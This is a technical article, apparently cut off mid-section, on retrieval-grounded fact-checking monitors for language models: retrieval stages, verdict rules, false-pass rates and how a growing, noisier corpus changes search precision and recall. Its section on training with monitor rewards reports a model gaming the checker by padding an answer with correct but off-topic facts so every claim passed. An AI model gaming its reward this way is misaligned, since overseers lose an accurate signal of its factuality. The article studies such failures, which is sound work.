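# Retrieval-grounded fact-checking monitors when the evidence corpus grows and becomes noisier

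## How a retrieval-grounded monitor reaches a verdict

A retrieval-grounded fact-checking monitor checks a language model's statements against a collection of documents, or *corpus*, such as Wikipedia, the web, or a company's own files. It takes a statement from the model's answer, searches the corpus for relevant text, and passes both to a second model, which decides whether the text supports the statement. Developers use these monitors to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

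A retrieval-grounded monitor lets a person read the document behind a verdict, and adding a document extends what the monitor can check without retraining. Its weakness is that it can use only what its search retrieves. As a corpus grows, it picks up duplicates, outdated pages and text of doubtful origin. Whether that affects the verdict depends on the steps between the corpus and the verdict, each of which can lose evidence in a different way.

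### From an answer to a packet of evidence

Suppose a model writes: "Acme makes drilling equipment. Its founder was born in France, and the firm is widely admired." The monitor first splits the answer into *claims*, short statements that it can check one at a time. It may drop the remark about admiration as opinion. It also has to turn "its founder" into "the founder of Acme", because it searches for evidence on each claim separately. In *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, a review of 198 studies, Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that very small claims can lose the context that made them checkable. The monitor also never checks a claim that it leaves out at this step.

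Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built the claim about the founder in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* so that no single text could settle it. The monitor needs three texts: Mira founded Acme; Mira was born in Alder; Alder is a city in France. A group of texts that together suffice to support or refute a claim is an *evidence set*. Any two of the texts in this set are of very little use without the third.

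Before a claim arrives, an indexing program cuts the documents into *passages*, each from a sentence or two to a page long. The search then scores passages against the claim, usually in one of two ways. *Sparse retrieval* counts shared words. BM25, the standard formula, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for passage length. *Dense retrieval* uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the network Pavlíček and colleagues used), and ranks passages by how closely their vectors align with the claim's. The sentence about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim, so sparse retrieval ranks it no higher than thousands of other sentences about French towns. Dense retrieval can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the claim, but a passage close in meaning may not bear on whether the claim is true.

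Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists. A common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, gives each passage 1/(60 + r) points for its rank r in each list, counting from 0, and adds them. A passage at rank 10 in both lists gets 2/70, about 0.029, so it ranks above a passage that is at rank 0 in one list and absent from the other, which gets 1/60, about 0.017. The merged list is the *candidate pool*, at most 40 passages in this system. A *reranker*, a slower model that processes the claim and a passage together, then reorders the pool, and the top few passages become the *packet* given to the judging model. Here the packet holds up to eight passages and 16,000 characters.

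A search's *recall* is the share of the relevant passages in the corpus that it returns, and its *precision at k* is the share of its first k results that are relevant. If a corpus holds five relevant passages and a search returns ten results that include four of them, recall is 80% and precision at 10 is 40%. In the candidate pool, recall matters more than exact order because a reranker can move a passage from rank 38 to rank 1 but cannot add one that the first search missed.

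### Three verdicts

The *judge*, usually a general language model, reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict. The usual three verdicts come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset and task that most later work uses or adapts. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia sentences. Annotators then labelled each claim as *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*, without knowing which sentence it came from. A system receives a claim and the introductory sections of Wikipedia, and must return the right label and, if the label is *supported* or *refuted*, a complete evidence set. For instance, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, it needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. About 17% of the claims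 require combining sentences like this.

Refuting evidence can be hard to find because the claim often lacks the words that would lead to it. For example, "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is refuted by a sentence saying that Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii. It can also be hard to choose between "refuted" and the third verdict, "not enough information", which is an *abstention*. A page that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer is not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough information" in such cases unless they found more explicit evidence.

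Their first system labeled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. For about 19% of claims, then, it reached the correct label from wrong or incomplete evidence. The lower score may be too low, because ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence sentences that experts with no suggested time limit found, and the system could have cited good evidence that nobody had recorded. But the three labels were equally common, so guessing alone would get about a third of them right. Either way, label accuracy is a poor guide to whether the search worked.

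Newer judges return more than a label. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the judge also states whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program then checks the reply for consistency and, among other rules, accepts "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The packet contained the sentence that refutes it, and the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

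A benchmark correctly counts that as an error, but whether it would have harmed anyone depends on how the monitor handles abstentions.

### False passes and false alarms

A last rule turns the verdict into an action: pass the claim, flag it, or withhold it until a person or a further search has settled the matter. This rule can go wrong in two directions. In a *false pass*, the monitor marks a false or unsupported claim as supported. In a *false alarm*, it flags a true claim that the corpus could have supported. (A true claim for which the corpus holds no evidence belongs to neither group. "Unsupported" is then the correct result for that corpus, however annoying it may be to the reader.)

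Abstentions move errors from one side to the other. Take 100 invented claims, 80 of them true and supportable and 20 false:

| Judge's verdict | 80 true claims | 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 66 | 3 |
| Refuted | 4 | 12 |
| Not enough information | 10 | 5 |

With the same judge and evidence, the monitor makes 8 false passes and 4 false alarms if it passes abstentions as though they were supported, and 3 false passes and 14 false alarms if it flags them. A comparison between two monitors, or between one monitor before and after its corpus has grown, is therefore of little use unless it is clear how each treated abstentions.

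OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a working version of the rule, in a monitor that developers can attach to their own products. The developer uploads reference documents, and the monitor flags an answer if it contains a factual claim that the documents contradict or do not support, provided the judge's confidence reaches a threshold (the suggested starting value is 0.7). The monitor therefore tends to flag an answer when the evidence is insufficient, rather than abstain. If the judge's reply is malformed, however, the monitor by default does not flag the answer and returns an error message. Pavlíček and colleagues instead record such failures as a separate outcome, which seems safer for anyone who wants to know how often the monitor has actually checked something.

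OpenAI tested this monitor on 300 statements about three companies, with 15 of their financial filings as the corpus. Half the statements were contradicted or unsupported, and the rest were supported or contained nothing to check. At the setting where the default judge caught 90% of the bad statements, 79% of its flags were correct. It therefore caught about 135 bad statements and flagged about 36 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 24%. If only one statement in twenty were bad in real use, the same rates would give 45 correct flags and 228 false alarms per 1,000 statements, so about five flags in six would be wrong. Users who see that many false alarms will soon ignore the flags or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold lets more bad statements through. OpenAI also ran the test on document stores from 1 to 105 megabytes, and it advises developers to prefer concise, authoritative sources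 to large, noisy ones.

### Long answers, from FActScore to current monitors

FEVER starts from a single claim. A model's answer may contain dozens, some true and some false, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by scoring the parts. They broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is

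f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y),

and the score of a model is the average over the answers it gives. Human checkers put ChatGPT, in its early-2023 form, at 58% and the older InstructGPT at 42.5%. At 26 to 41 facts per biography the human work cost about $4 an answer, so Min and colleagues automated it.

FActScore's comparison of automated judges shows that retrieval helps keep a judge from accepting false statements. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts from memory, it gave a score of 82%, almost double the human figure, which means it accepted a great many false statements. With passages from Wikipedia, it gave a score of 47.6%. Most of ChatGPT's errors as a judge were false statements it accepted as true.

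SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and checks that it is relevant to the question. The model then writes up to five search queries, one after another, and gives a verdict based on the results. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE makes up to 13 calls to models and search engines per claim, and that it made 107 searches per answer in the paper's tests.

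Much of the work since then has tried to make this process more efficient. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of the resulting systems. VeriFastScore gathers the evidence first, then extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass of a trained model. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search where the model is already confident, but it reads longer passages from the documents it does retrieve. EAVer uses one trained model for the whole process. The model groups claims about the same subject, rates its confidence in each claim, and searches only for groups that contain a claim with low confidence. It then writes a short summary of the findings to use when checking later claims. It uses about three searches per answer.

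Zheng and colleagues report a "false support rate", which is the share of unsupported claims that a monitor labels as supported. This is the same as the false-pass rate, and it is high in every case.

| Monitor | Searches per answer | False passes, VeriFastScore test set | False passes, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | none | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | none | 74% | 61% |
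| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore, with GPT-4.1 | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% |

The GPT-4.1 rows come closest to isolating the effect of search. SAFE's hundred searches lowered the false-pass rate by ten points on one test set and raised it by four on the other. The comparison is loose because each system splits answers into claims differently, but it gives little support to the idea that more searching fixes a judge that accepts claims too easily. The two trained monitors did better with far fewer searches.

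EAVer skips the search when its model rates every claim in a group as high-confidence, so a better or worse corpus would not change those verdicts. On the VeriFastScore test set, verdicts on high-confidence claims were right 85% of the time, and improving the corpus would not correct any errors made without a search.

AI companies use similar systems to evaluate new models. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in each answer, then check them in batches of ten with a web browser and mark each one true, false or unsure. For answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used another grading model with web access, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI thought the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but with a quarter of the claims in dispute, a small change in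 a monitor's quality could go unnoticed. OpenAI also used a web-connected grader to measure the error rates in its August *GPT-5.6* (2026) update.

### The monitor as a teacher

The monitors described so far either flag answers for users or measure a finished model. Developers also use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Using a monitor as the scoring program rewards the model for being factual.

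In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simple binary reward. An answer scores 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. For each training prompt, they collected up to ten web pages in advance and dropped prompts that yielded fewer than three. During training, BM25 retrieved eight chunks of those pages for each answer, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against them without splitting it into claims.

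They trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B in this way. Its share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and its share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. In biographies, the number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the training mostly removed errors. On short questions, the model learned to say that it did not know, and did so for 55% of one question set. The short-answer result is more reliable because those questions have answer keys, whereas the long answers were graded by another retrieval-based checker, which may share some of the reward's flaws.

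This reward gives full credit when the search finds nothing useful. A false claim that no retrieved page contradicts gets the same reward as a true one, so whenever the search misses the refuting evidence, the claim passes and training reinforces it. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by running a Google search with each prompt's reference answer, so that the stored pages would probably cover the subject. A search through a large, noisy corpus doesn't have that safeguard. A reward that counts only supported claims has the opposite fault, because it penalizes true statements when the search fails and so trains the model to avoid anything obscure. The team also tried a reward of this type, based on a claim-by-claim checker called VeriScore. It cut errors in long answers to 40.6%, nearly as low as the first reward did, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell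 from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the first reward.

Models also learn to game the checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early version of their model that received the question "Who is Leon Wildes?", replied that he was an immigration attorney, and went on to recite correct facts about immigration law. Every claim passed. Their remedy was to reward three things at once:

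R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise; λ and μ set the weights. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. With this reward, hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six test sets, and answers contained 23% more supported facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and the simple binary one as its two representative baselines. Speed constrains all such work. VeriScore originally took two minutes per answer, and the team had to cut that to under five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops live search from training because of its cost.

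### The chain from corpus to verdict

For a claim whose evidence is somewhere in the corpus, the steps between search and verdict combine into one product:

P(evidence guides a correct verdict) = P(in pool) × P(in packet, given pool) × P(judged correctly, given packet)

The first factor is the chance that the search returns a complete evidence set among its candidates. The second is the chance that the whole set is then selected for the packet. The last covers the judge and any program that checks its reply, so it includes the Labor Day error.

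If the factors were, hypothetically, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, their product would be only 0.61, even though each is fairly high. The monitor would then fail to reach a correct verdict on about four in ten claims for which the corpus contains the evidence. It does worse on claims that need several passages, like the one about Acme's founder. If the search finds each of three necessary passages with probability 0.90, and the three chances are independent, it finds all of them only 73% of the time. The chances are rarely independent in real searches, but a claim that needs several passages still gives the search more chances to fail.

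As a corpus grows, the factors don't necessarily change together. More passages compete for the 40 places in the pool, the reranker has more near-misses to sort through, and the judge may receive more plausible but unhelpful passages. Each problem has a different remedy. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence from stage to stage because final accuracy doesn't show which factor has fallen.

The product also omits correct verdicts that a judge reaches without the evidence, either because it learned the fact in training or because it guessed correctly. Suppose the judge is right half the time when the packet lacks the evidence. With the numbers above, the evidence is missing for 28% of claims, so these verdicts add 14 points and bring accuracy to 75%. If the corpus then grows until P(in pool) drops from 0.90 to 0.70, correct verdicts based on the evidence fall from 61% to 48% of claims,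 but accuracy falls only from 75% to 70%, less than half as much.

How well a judge's memory can make up for a failed search depends on the subject. Min and colleagues found that the share of correct facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. A test of well-known facts will therefore make a failing search look better than it is, and memory will help very little when a company uses the same monitor on its own unpublished files.

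## Why a larger corpus can raise or lower precision

In 1997, seven research groups ran 50 queries on a corpus of 7.5 million documents and on a 10% sample of it. They did this for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly campaign in which groups test their search systems on shared documents and queries, and human assessors judge the results. *Scaling Up the TREC Collection* (Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman, 1999) reports that all seven groups had higher precision at 20 (the share of the first 20 results that are relevant) on the full corpus, with gains of 28% to 61%. City University's system, for example, rose from 0.320 to 0.515, or from about six relevant documents in the first 20 to about ten.

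Recent studies of search for language models find the opposite. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026), for instance, precision at 10 fell from 0.76 to 0.28 as an index grew from 54 documents to 1,128. The two results are compatible because the corpus grew in different ways in each experiment.

### Two kinds of growth

A corpus's *generality*, G, is the share of its documents that are relevant to a query. TREC's sample had about the same generality as the full corpus, so moving from the sample to the full corpus increased relevant and irrelevant documents by about the same factor, which is *proportional growth*. The 2026 experiment kept the 16 documents that answered its queries and added only irrelevant ones. This is *distractor-only growth*, and each added document lowers G.

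Robertson (2007), in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness*, gives the formula that connects generality to precision. If a search returns every document that scores at least t, its precision is

H(t) = G·F_R(t) / (G·F_R(t) + (1 − G)·F_N(t)),

where F_R(t) is the share of relevant documents that score at least t, and F_N(t) is the same share for irrelevant documents. Suppose a million documents include 100 relevant ones, and the threshold admits half of the relevant documents and one in 10,000 of the rest.

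| Corpus | Relevant documents returned | Irrelevant documents returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million documents | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 10 million, proportional growth | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 10 million, distractor-only growth | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

However, a monitor usually takes a fixed number of passages rather than everything above a threshold. In this example, 1,500 documents pass the threshold after proportional growth. A pool of 40 contains only the highest-scoring of these, which are more likely to be relevant than the rest, so precision at 40 rises. After distractor-only growth, the 40 are drawn from the same 50 relevant documents and ten times as many irrelevant ones as before.

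Early researchers seem to have had the second case in mind. Hawking and colleagues quote a 1983 textbook in which Salton and McGill expected precision to fall in larger collections, and suggest that the pair may have assumed falling generality. Salton (1972) had already warned, in *The “generality” effect and the retrieval evaluation for large collections*, that results from a small test collection carry over to a large one only as far as the generality of the two collections allows.

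Most real corpora probably grow in a way that lies between these two cases. TREC's large corpus, for example, started with 1.6 million documents, mostly news and government text, and added 5.9 million from other sources, three quarters of them USENET discussion posts. Assessors found 1.12 relevant documents per thousand in the older part and 0.18 per thousand in the new part, so the corpus grew 4.6-fold while the number of known relevant documents grew only 1.6-fold. The gap is partly an artifact, because the topics came from a task on the older kind of material and assessors saw only documents that some system had ranked in its first 20. Precision rose in the experiment because Hawking and colleagues compared the full mixture with a sample of the same mixture. If they had compared it with the older documents alone, generality would have fallen by about two thirds, and the result might have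 been quite different.

### Why the top of the list improves

Precision rose with corpus size in experiments by Hawking and colleagues, who list five possible reasons. The rise needs explaining because a corpus ten times larger, with the same mixture, also holds ten times as many irrelevant documents that score well. One possible reason is that the smaller sample has too few relevant documents to fill the top ranks. If it has only two for a topic, no system can exceed a precision of 0.1 at rank 20. Another is that a larger corpus gives a better estimate of how rare each word is, which formulas like BM25 rely on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the University of Waterloo's system used no such statistics and still improved by 29%.

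Under a third explanation, the full corpus is like ten copies of the sample. Its first 20 results would then be ten copies each of the sample's first two, so its precision at 20 would equal the sample's precision at 2. That is normally higher than the sample's precision at 20, because search systems rank the documents most likely to be relevant first.

Hawking and Robertson (2003) tested these ideas in *On Collection Size and Retrieval Effectiveness*. They used uniform samples, duplicated samples, and samples biased toward particular sources, according to *A Scalability Survey in IR and DL* (Imafouo, 2006). They found that small samples had lower precision mainly because they contained too few relevant documents. The ranking itself also contributed, since precision at a fixed rank fell in smaller samples even when there were enough relevant documents to fill the list. *The Very Large Collection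 and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) adds that a signal-detection model described the results well. In such a model, relevant and irrelevant documents each have their own distribution of scores, and the search works better the further apart the distributions are. Imafouo's own experiments extended the result to five retrieval models.

Robertson's later simulation shows the effect without the complications of real text. He generated scores for one topic with 128 relevant documents among 12.8 million, then drew 10,000 samples at each of a series of decreasing sizes, keeping generality (the proportion of relevant documents) constant.

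| Documents | Relevant | Precision at 10 | Precision in the top 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 128 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| 6.4 million | 64 | 0.362 | 0.152 |
| 3.2 million | 32 | 0.322 | 0.152 |
| 1.6 million | 16 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| 0.8 million | 8 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
| 0.4 million | 4 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The last column gives precision at rank 320 in the largest corpus and rank 10 in the smallest, which is the same fraction of each, and it barely changes. The first ten results in the large corpus come from a smaller top fraction of the ranking, but the search itself is no better.

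### A rule for comparing corpora of different sizes

Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer expressed this as a formula in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*. They treat a corpus as n documents drawn at random from a much larger population. Each document has a population rank r, the share of the population that scores at least as high as it does, so a document with r = 0.001 is in the top 0.1%. Let P(ρ) be the share of documents in the population with r ≤ ρ that are relevant. P(ρ) depends on the search system and the population, but not on the size of the corpus.

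The kth result in a corpus of n documents has a population rank of about k/n. Cormack and colleagues treat each result as representing a slice of the population centered on that value. The first slice is centered on 1/n and runs from 0 to 2/n, and after k results the slices reach (k + 1)/n. Precision at k in the corpus therefore estimates P(ρ) at ρ = (k + 1)/n. The extra 1 arises because the first k results are a random draw from all the documents in the population that score above result k + 1, which has a population rank of about (k + 1)/n.

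Two corpora from the same population should then have equal precision wherever ρ is equal:

precision at k₁ in n₁ documents = precision at k₂ in n₂ documents, when (k₁ + 1)/n₁ = (k₂ + 1)/n₂.

For the top 10 of 500,000 documents, ρ is (10 + 1)/500,000. The same ρ in a corpus of 5 million requires k₂ + 1 = 110, so the top 10 of the smaller corpus correspond to the top 109 of the larger. If 40% of the smaller corpus's top 10 are relevant, about 40% of the larger corpus's top 109 are too, and the share should be higher among its top 10.

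The rule can't be used to predict how much better precision will be, because the top 10 results from the corpus of 5 million correspond to a tenth of one result in the smaller corpus. The lowest rank at which precision can be measured there is 1, and precision at that rank predicts precision at rank 19 in a corpus ten times larger. TREC's precision at 20 is almost exactly at this limit, so it should be close to the share of topics for which the sample's first result was relevant.

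Cormack and colleagues tested the rule on the main TREC-6 collection of about 540,000 documents. They drew 200 random subsets at each of eight sizes, from 1/128 of the collection (about 4,200 documents) to the whole. For three search runs, one of which used manually written queries, they plotted precision at k against (k + 1)/n. The curves for the different sizes nearly coincided. Estimates based on only the first result were slightly too high, and individual estimates varied more for small samples and small k. This is good evidence for the rule, which applies only to random samples of one collection. The test did not cover a corpus that grows by taking in a different kind of document.

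For a monitor with a pool of 40, tenfold proportional growth makes the whole pool about as precise as the first three results used to be. Recall falls at the same time, because the number of relevant documents grows while the pool does not. In Robertson's smallest corpus, the first ten results contain on average 1.5 of the 4 relevant documents, a recall of 38%. In his largest, they contain 4 of 128, or 3%. In an extreme case from *SPECTRA* (2026), a tool that generates artificial test collections, BM25 ranked documents almost perfectly, but its recall at 100 was only 16% because a typical query had 666 relevant documents.

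That loss is harmless when any one passage can settle the claim. For example, the hundredth page that confirms a date of birth adds little. When many documents support a claim, recall matters less than whether the pool contains at least one of them, and proportional growth makes that more likely.

### Where the rise can stop

Robertson expected precision at a fixed rank to approach 1 as a corpus grows, under reasonable assumptions about the scores. Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003), in *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*, showed mathematically that this usually happens, but that precision approaches a constant limit instead for some score distributions.

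As a corpus grows, the scores of its first ten results rise, and so does t. By the formula for H(t), precision then depends on the ratio F_R(t)/F_N(t). If the ratio grows without limit, precision approaches 1. If it settles at a constant c, precision settles at Gc/(Gc + 1 − G). With one relevant document in 10,000 and c = 10,000, that limit is about one half, however large the corpus becomes. If irrelevant documents start to outnumber relevant ones again at the very highest scores, precision falls.

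Robertson's own simulation has this last property. He gave relevant documents a normal distribution of scores (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.25) and irrelevant documents an exponential one (mean 0.1). This pair fits observed scores well, but he knew it was unreliable at the extremes. With his numbers, the formula predicts that precision at 10 peaks at about 43% in a corpus of roughly 30 million documents, a little over twice the largest he simulated. Beyond that size, irrelevant documents make up more and more of the top results because the exponential distribution has the longer tail.

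We can't infer the shape of such a tail from a small test collection. In a monitor's corpus, it could include a forum post that asks whether Acme's founder was born in France. The post shares nearly every word with the claim but gives no evidence for or against it. If a corpus gains enough text of this kind, proportional growth will stop improving precision.

### When only distractors are added

Suppose the evidence is a single passage that ranks first, and N documents that don't bear on the claim are added. If each outranks the evidence with probability p, the evidence drops by about pN places and leaves a list of k places once pN passes k. With p = 1 in 100,000, a million new documents put about ten ahead of the evidence, which pushes it out of a packet of eight unless a reranker moves it up. Four million put about 40 ahead, and the evidence is then close to dropping out of the candidate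 pool.

For any one claim, the evidence drops out of the pool quite suddenly as the corpus grows. The drop depends on pN, where p is the chance that an added document outranks the evidence and N is the number of added documents. If the added documents are independent of each other, the evidence is still in a pool of 40 about 95% of the time when pN is 30, 48% when it is 40, and 6% when it is 50. Averaged over many claims, the decline is gradual because p varies enormously between claims. If four claims have p of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million, their evidence leaves the pool at about 40,000, 400,000, 4 million and 40 million added documents. Each tenfold increase in added documents removes the evidence for one more claim, so a test that only doubles the corpus may find almost no effect.

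Some searches have a much higher p than these. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), the pool held only 2,489 passages, but the right passage was missing from the top ten for 45% of questions. For those questions, at least one distractor in 250 outranked the right passage. At that rate, about 4,000 distractors would outrank the evidence in a pool of a million passages.

The probability p that an added document ranks above the evidence depends on what is added. In a search for the founder of a drilling company, a million added recipes with p = 1 in a million would put about one document ahead of the evidence, while ten thousand company profiles with p = 1 in 100 would put about a hundred ahead. So the size of a corpus, in documents or gigabytes, is a poor measure of how hard it is to search.

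With duplicates in the corpus, the expected number of documents ranked ahead of the evidence is still pN, but those documents come in groups, because when a page outranks the evidence, its copies do too. *AdaWidth* (2026) allows for this by replacing corpus size and list length in its bound with adjustable powers of each. A monitor can also remove copies before it fills the pool, so that only distinct documents compete with the evidence.

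### Coverage against ranking

So far the evidence has been in the corpus from the start. The usual reason to enlarge a corpus is that it often isn't, and a new document may be the first to settle a claim. For a claim picked at random,

P(evidence in pool) = P(evidence in corpus) × P(in pool, given that it is in the corpus).

A larger corpus contains evidence for more claims, but its distractors make that evidence harder to find. Suppose an expansion raises coverage from 60% to 80% of claims, while the chance of finding evidence that exists drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The retrieved pool then contains evidence for 60% of claims instead of 54%. This net gain of six points combines 15 points of newly settled claims with a loss of 9 points of claims that the monitor could settle before. The average over all claims would improve, but a user who keeps checking the same sort of claim might notice only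 the loss.

Shao, He and colleagues (2024) ran the largest openly published experiment on this trade-off at the time, described in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. They assembled 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from the web, books, scientific papers and other sources, and sampled random fractions of them to create smaller corpora. For each question, a model received the three highest-ranked passages of 256 words. The scores below are for Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023.

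| Test | No retrieval | 2018 Wikipedia only | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On both factual tests, scores rose steadily as the random fractions grew. The comparison with Wikipedia is more informative about ranking. Annotators had taken the answers to Natural Questions from a 2018 Wikipedia, so that corpus already covered them. Adding a few hundred times as much text neither raised nor lowered the Natural Questions score. On TriviaQA, whose answers also come from the wider web, it raised the score by more than four points. Shao and colleagues also found that the search mostly drew on the kind of source that suited the question, such as scientific papers for medical exams. In the arithmetic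 above, most of the added text had a very small p.

In this case, the benefit of greater coverage seems to have outweighed the losses from imperfect ranking. When the team retrieved 500 passages and used a reranker to pick the best three, scores on both factual tests rose. They rose further when an idealized reranker could look up the correct answer, so the search was leaving useful passages below the top three. Larger samples contain more duplicates, and removing them helped keep the gains on Natural Questions from leveling off.

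The medical results are weaker. A stronger model gained little on MedQA as the corpus grew, and Llama-2 scored slightly higher with books alone (39.8) than with all the sources combined. Shao and colleagues suspect that the collection lacked the right medical sources and that the questions require reasoning more than facts. They also mention that an earlier web corpus of 90 billion tokens did not always beat Wikipedia.

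The study did not test noisy growth, because most of its sources had already been through quality filters, which is probably why further filtering made little difference. It also measured answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims, and a model can answer a question from memory when the search fails.

Later experiments suggest that search agents, which rewrite their queries as they go, can cope with corpus growth from unrelated text. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) kept the evidence for 100 questions fixed and enlarged the corpus from 100,000 to 800,000 documents with general web pages. Its agent answered between 70% and 74% of the questions correctly throughout. A second query can have a much lower p than the first, so an agent can find evidence that a single search would miss. However, random web pages compete only weakly with the evidence, and an eightfold increase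 is less than one step on the tenfold scale. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) enlarged its corpus about tenfold with educational web pages, and BM25 improved, probably because of better word statistics. Scores for other search methods fell, which was unavoidable because the scoring counted every unjudged new document as irrelevant.

As a corpus grows, new documents also become less likely to cover new subtopics. In *The Impact of Collection Size on Relevance and Diversity*, Koolen and Kamps (2010) drew random samples from 50 million web pages and used 50 topics that assessors had divided into 180 subtopics. A 5% sample contained a relevant page for more than 40% of the subtopics, and a 30% sample for more than 80%. The remaining pages mostly repeated subtopics already covered, and the number of relevant pages per subtopic rose from about 4 in a 10% sample to 21 in the full corpus.

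Because of this repetition, the results covered fewer subtopics. The first ten results for each topic covered about 50 subtopics in total when the search ran on 40% of the corpus, and 41 when it ran on all of it. The search did not try to vary its results, and one that did would be less affected. But the finding matters for claims that need several passages. In a much larger corpus, pages saying that Mira founded Acme might fill all 40 places in the pool and leave out the sentence that puts Alder in France. The evidence set would then be incomplete despite its high precision.

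### Popular facts, rare facts and claims that nothing addresses

The same corpus can grow in both ways at once, depending on the claim. For a popular fact, such as the capital of a large country, growth is roughly proportional. New documents keep restating the fact, so pages that contain it fill the top of the ranking, and a monitor can miss most of them without harm. But a popular error can also spread this way.

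A rare fact may appear in only one document, and then Robertson's assumption of constant generality fails, as he notes for searches with a single right answer. Once that document is in the corpus, every document added later is a distractor. Suppose one page in a web of a billion pages states the fact, and one in a million of the others outranks it. In the full web, about 1,000 pages would outrank it. A random 4% sample of the web would have only a 4% chance of containing the page. If it did, about 40 pages would outrank it, giving it an even chance of reaching a pool of 40. Adding pages at random can't solve this problem, which requires a corpus chosen for its subject or a query specific enough that a smaller share of pages outranks the right one.

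Evidence against a false claim is often as hard to retrieve as a rare fact, even when the truth is well known. For example, a sentence about Hawaii refutes the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island, but many pages about Fiji's islands match the claim better, and each new one pushes the refutation further down the search results. As a corpus grows, a search may therefore miss refuting evidence sooner than supporting evidence, though how much sooner would depend on the search method.

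When no document addresses a claim, every retrieved passage is a distractor, so precision is zero at any corpus size. Details that a model invents are often claims of this kind, and the right verdict on them is "not enough information". A larger corpus may include a document that settles the claim, but until it does, growth only makes the best distractors look more relevant. With the exponentially distributed scores used in Robertson's simulation, the highest-scoring irrelevant document typically scores about 1.4 among a million and about 1.8 among 100 million, while the average relevant document scores 1.0. A monitor that abstains when no passage reaches a fixed score would therefore abstain less often as its corpus grew, and the passages it sent to the judge would look more like evidence.

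## Similarity search in a large index

As the corpus grows, a piece of evidence falls in the search ranking at a rate that depends on p, the chance that an added passage outranks it. In dense retrieval, a neural network converts the claim and every passage into vectors, and p depends on how close the evidence is to the claim compared with other passages. Developers train the network on queries paired with relevant passages, and it learns to place texts on the same subject close together, whether or not one is evidence for the other.

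### Passages that resemble a claim

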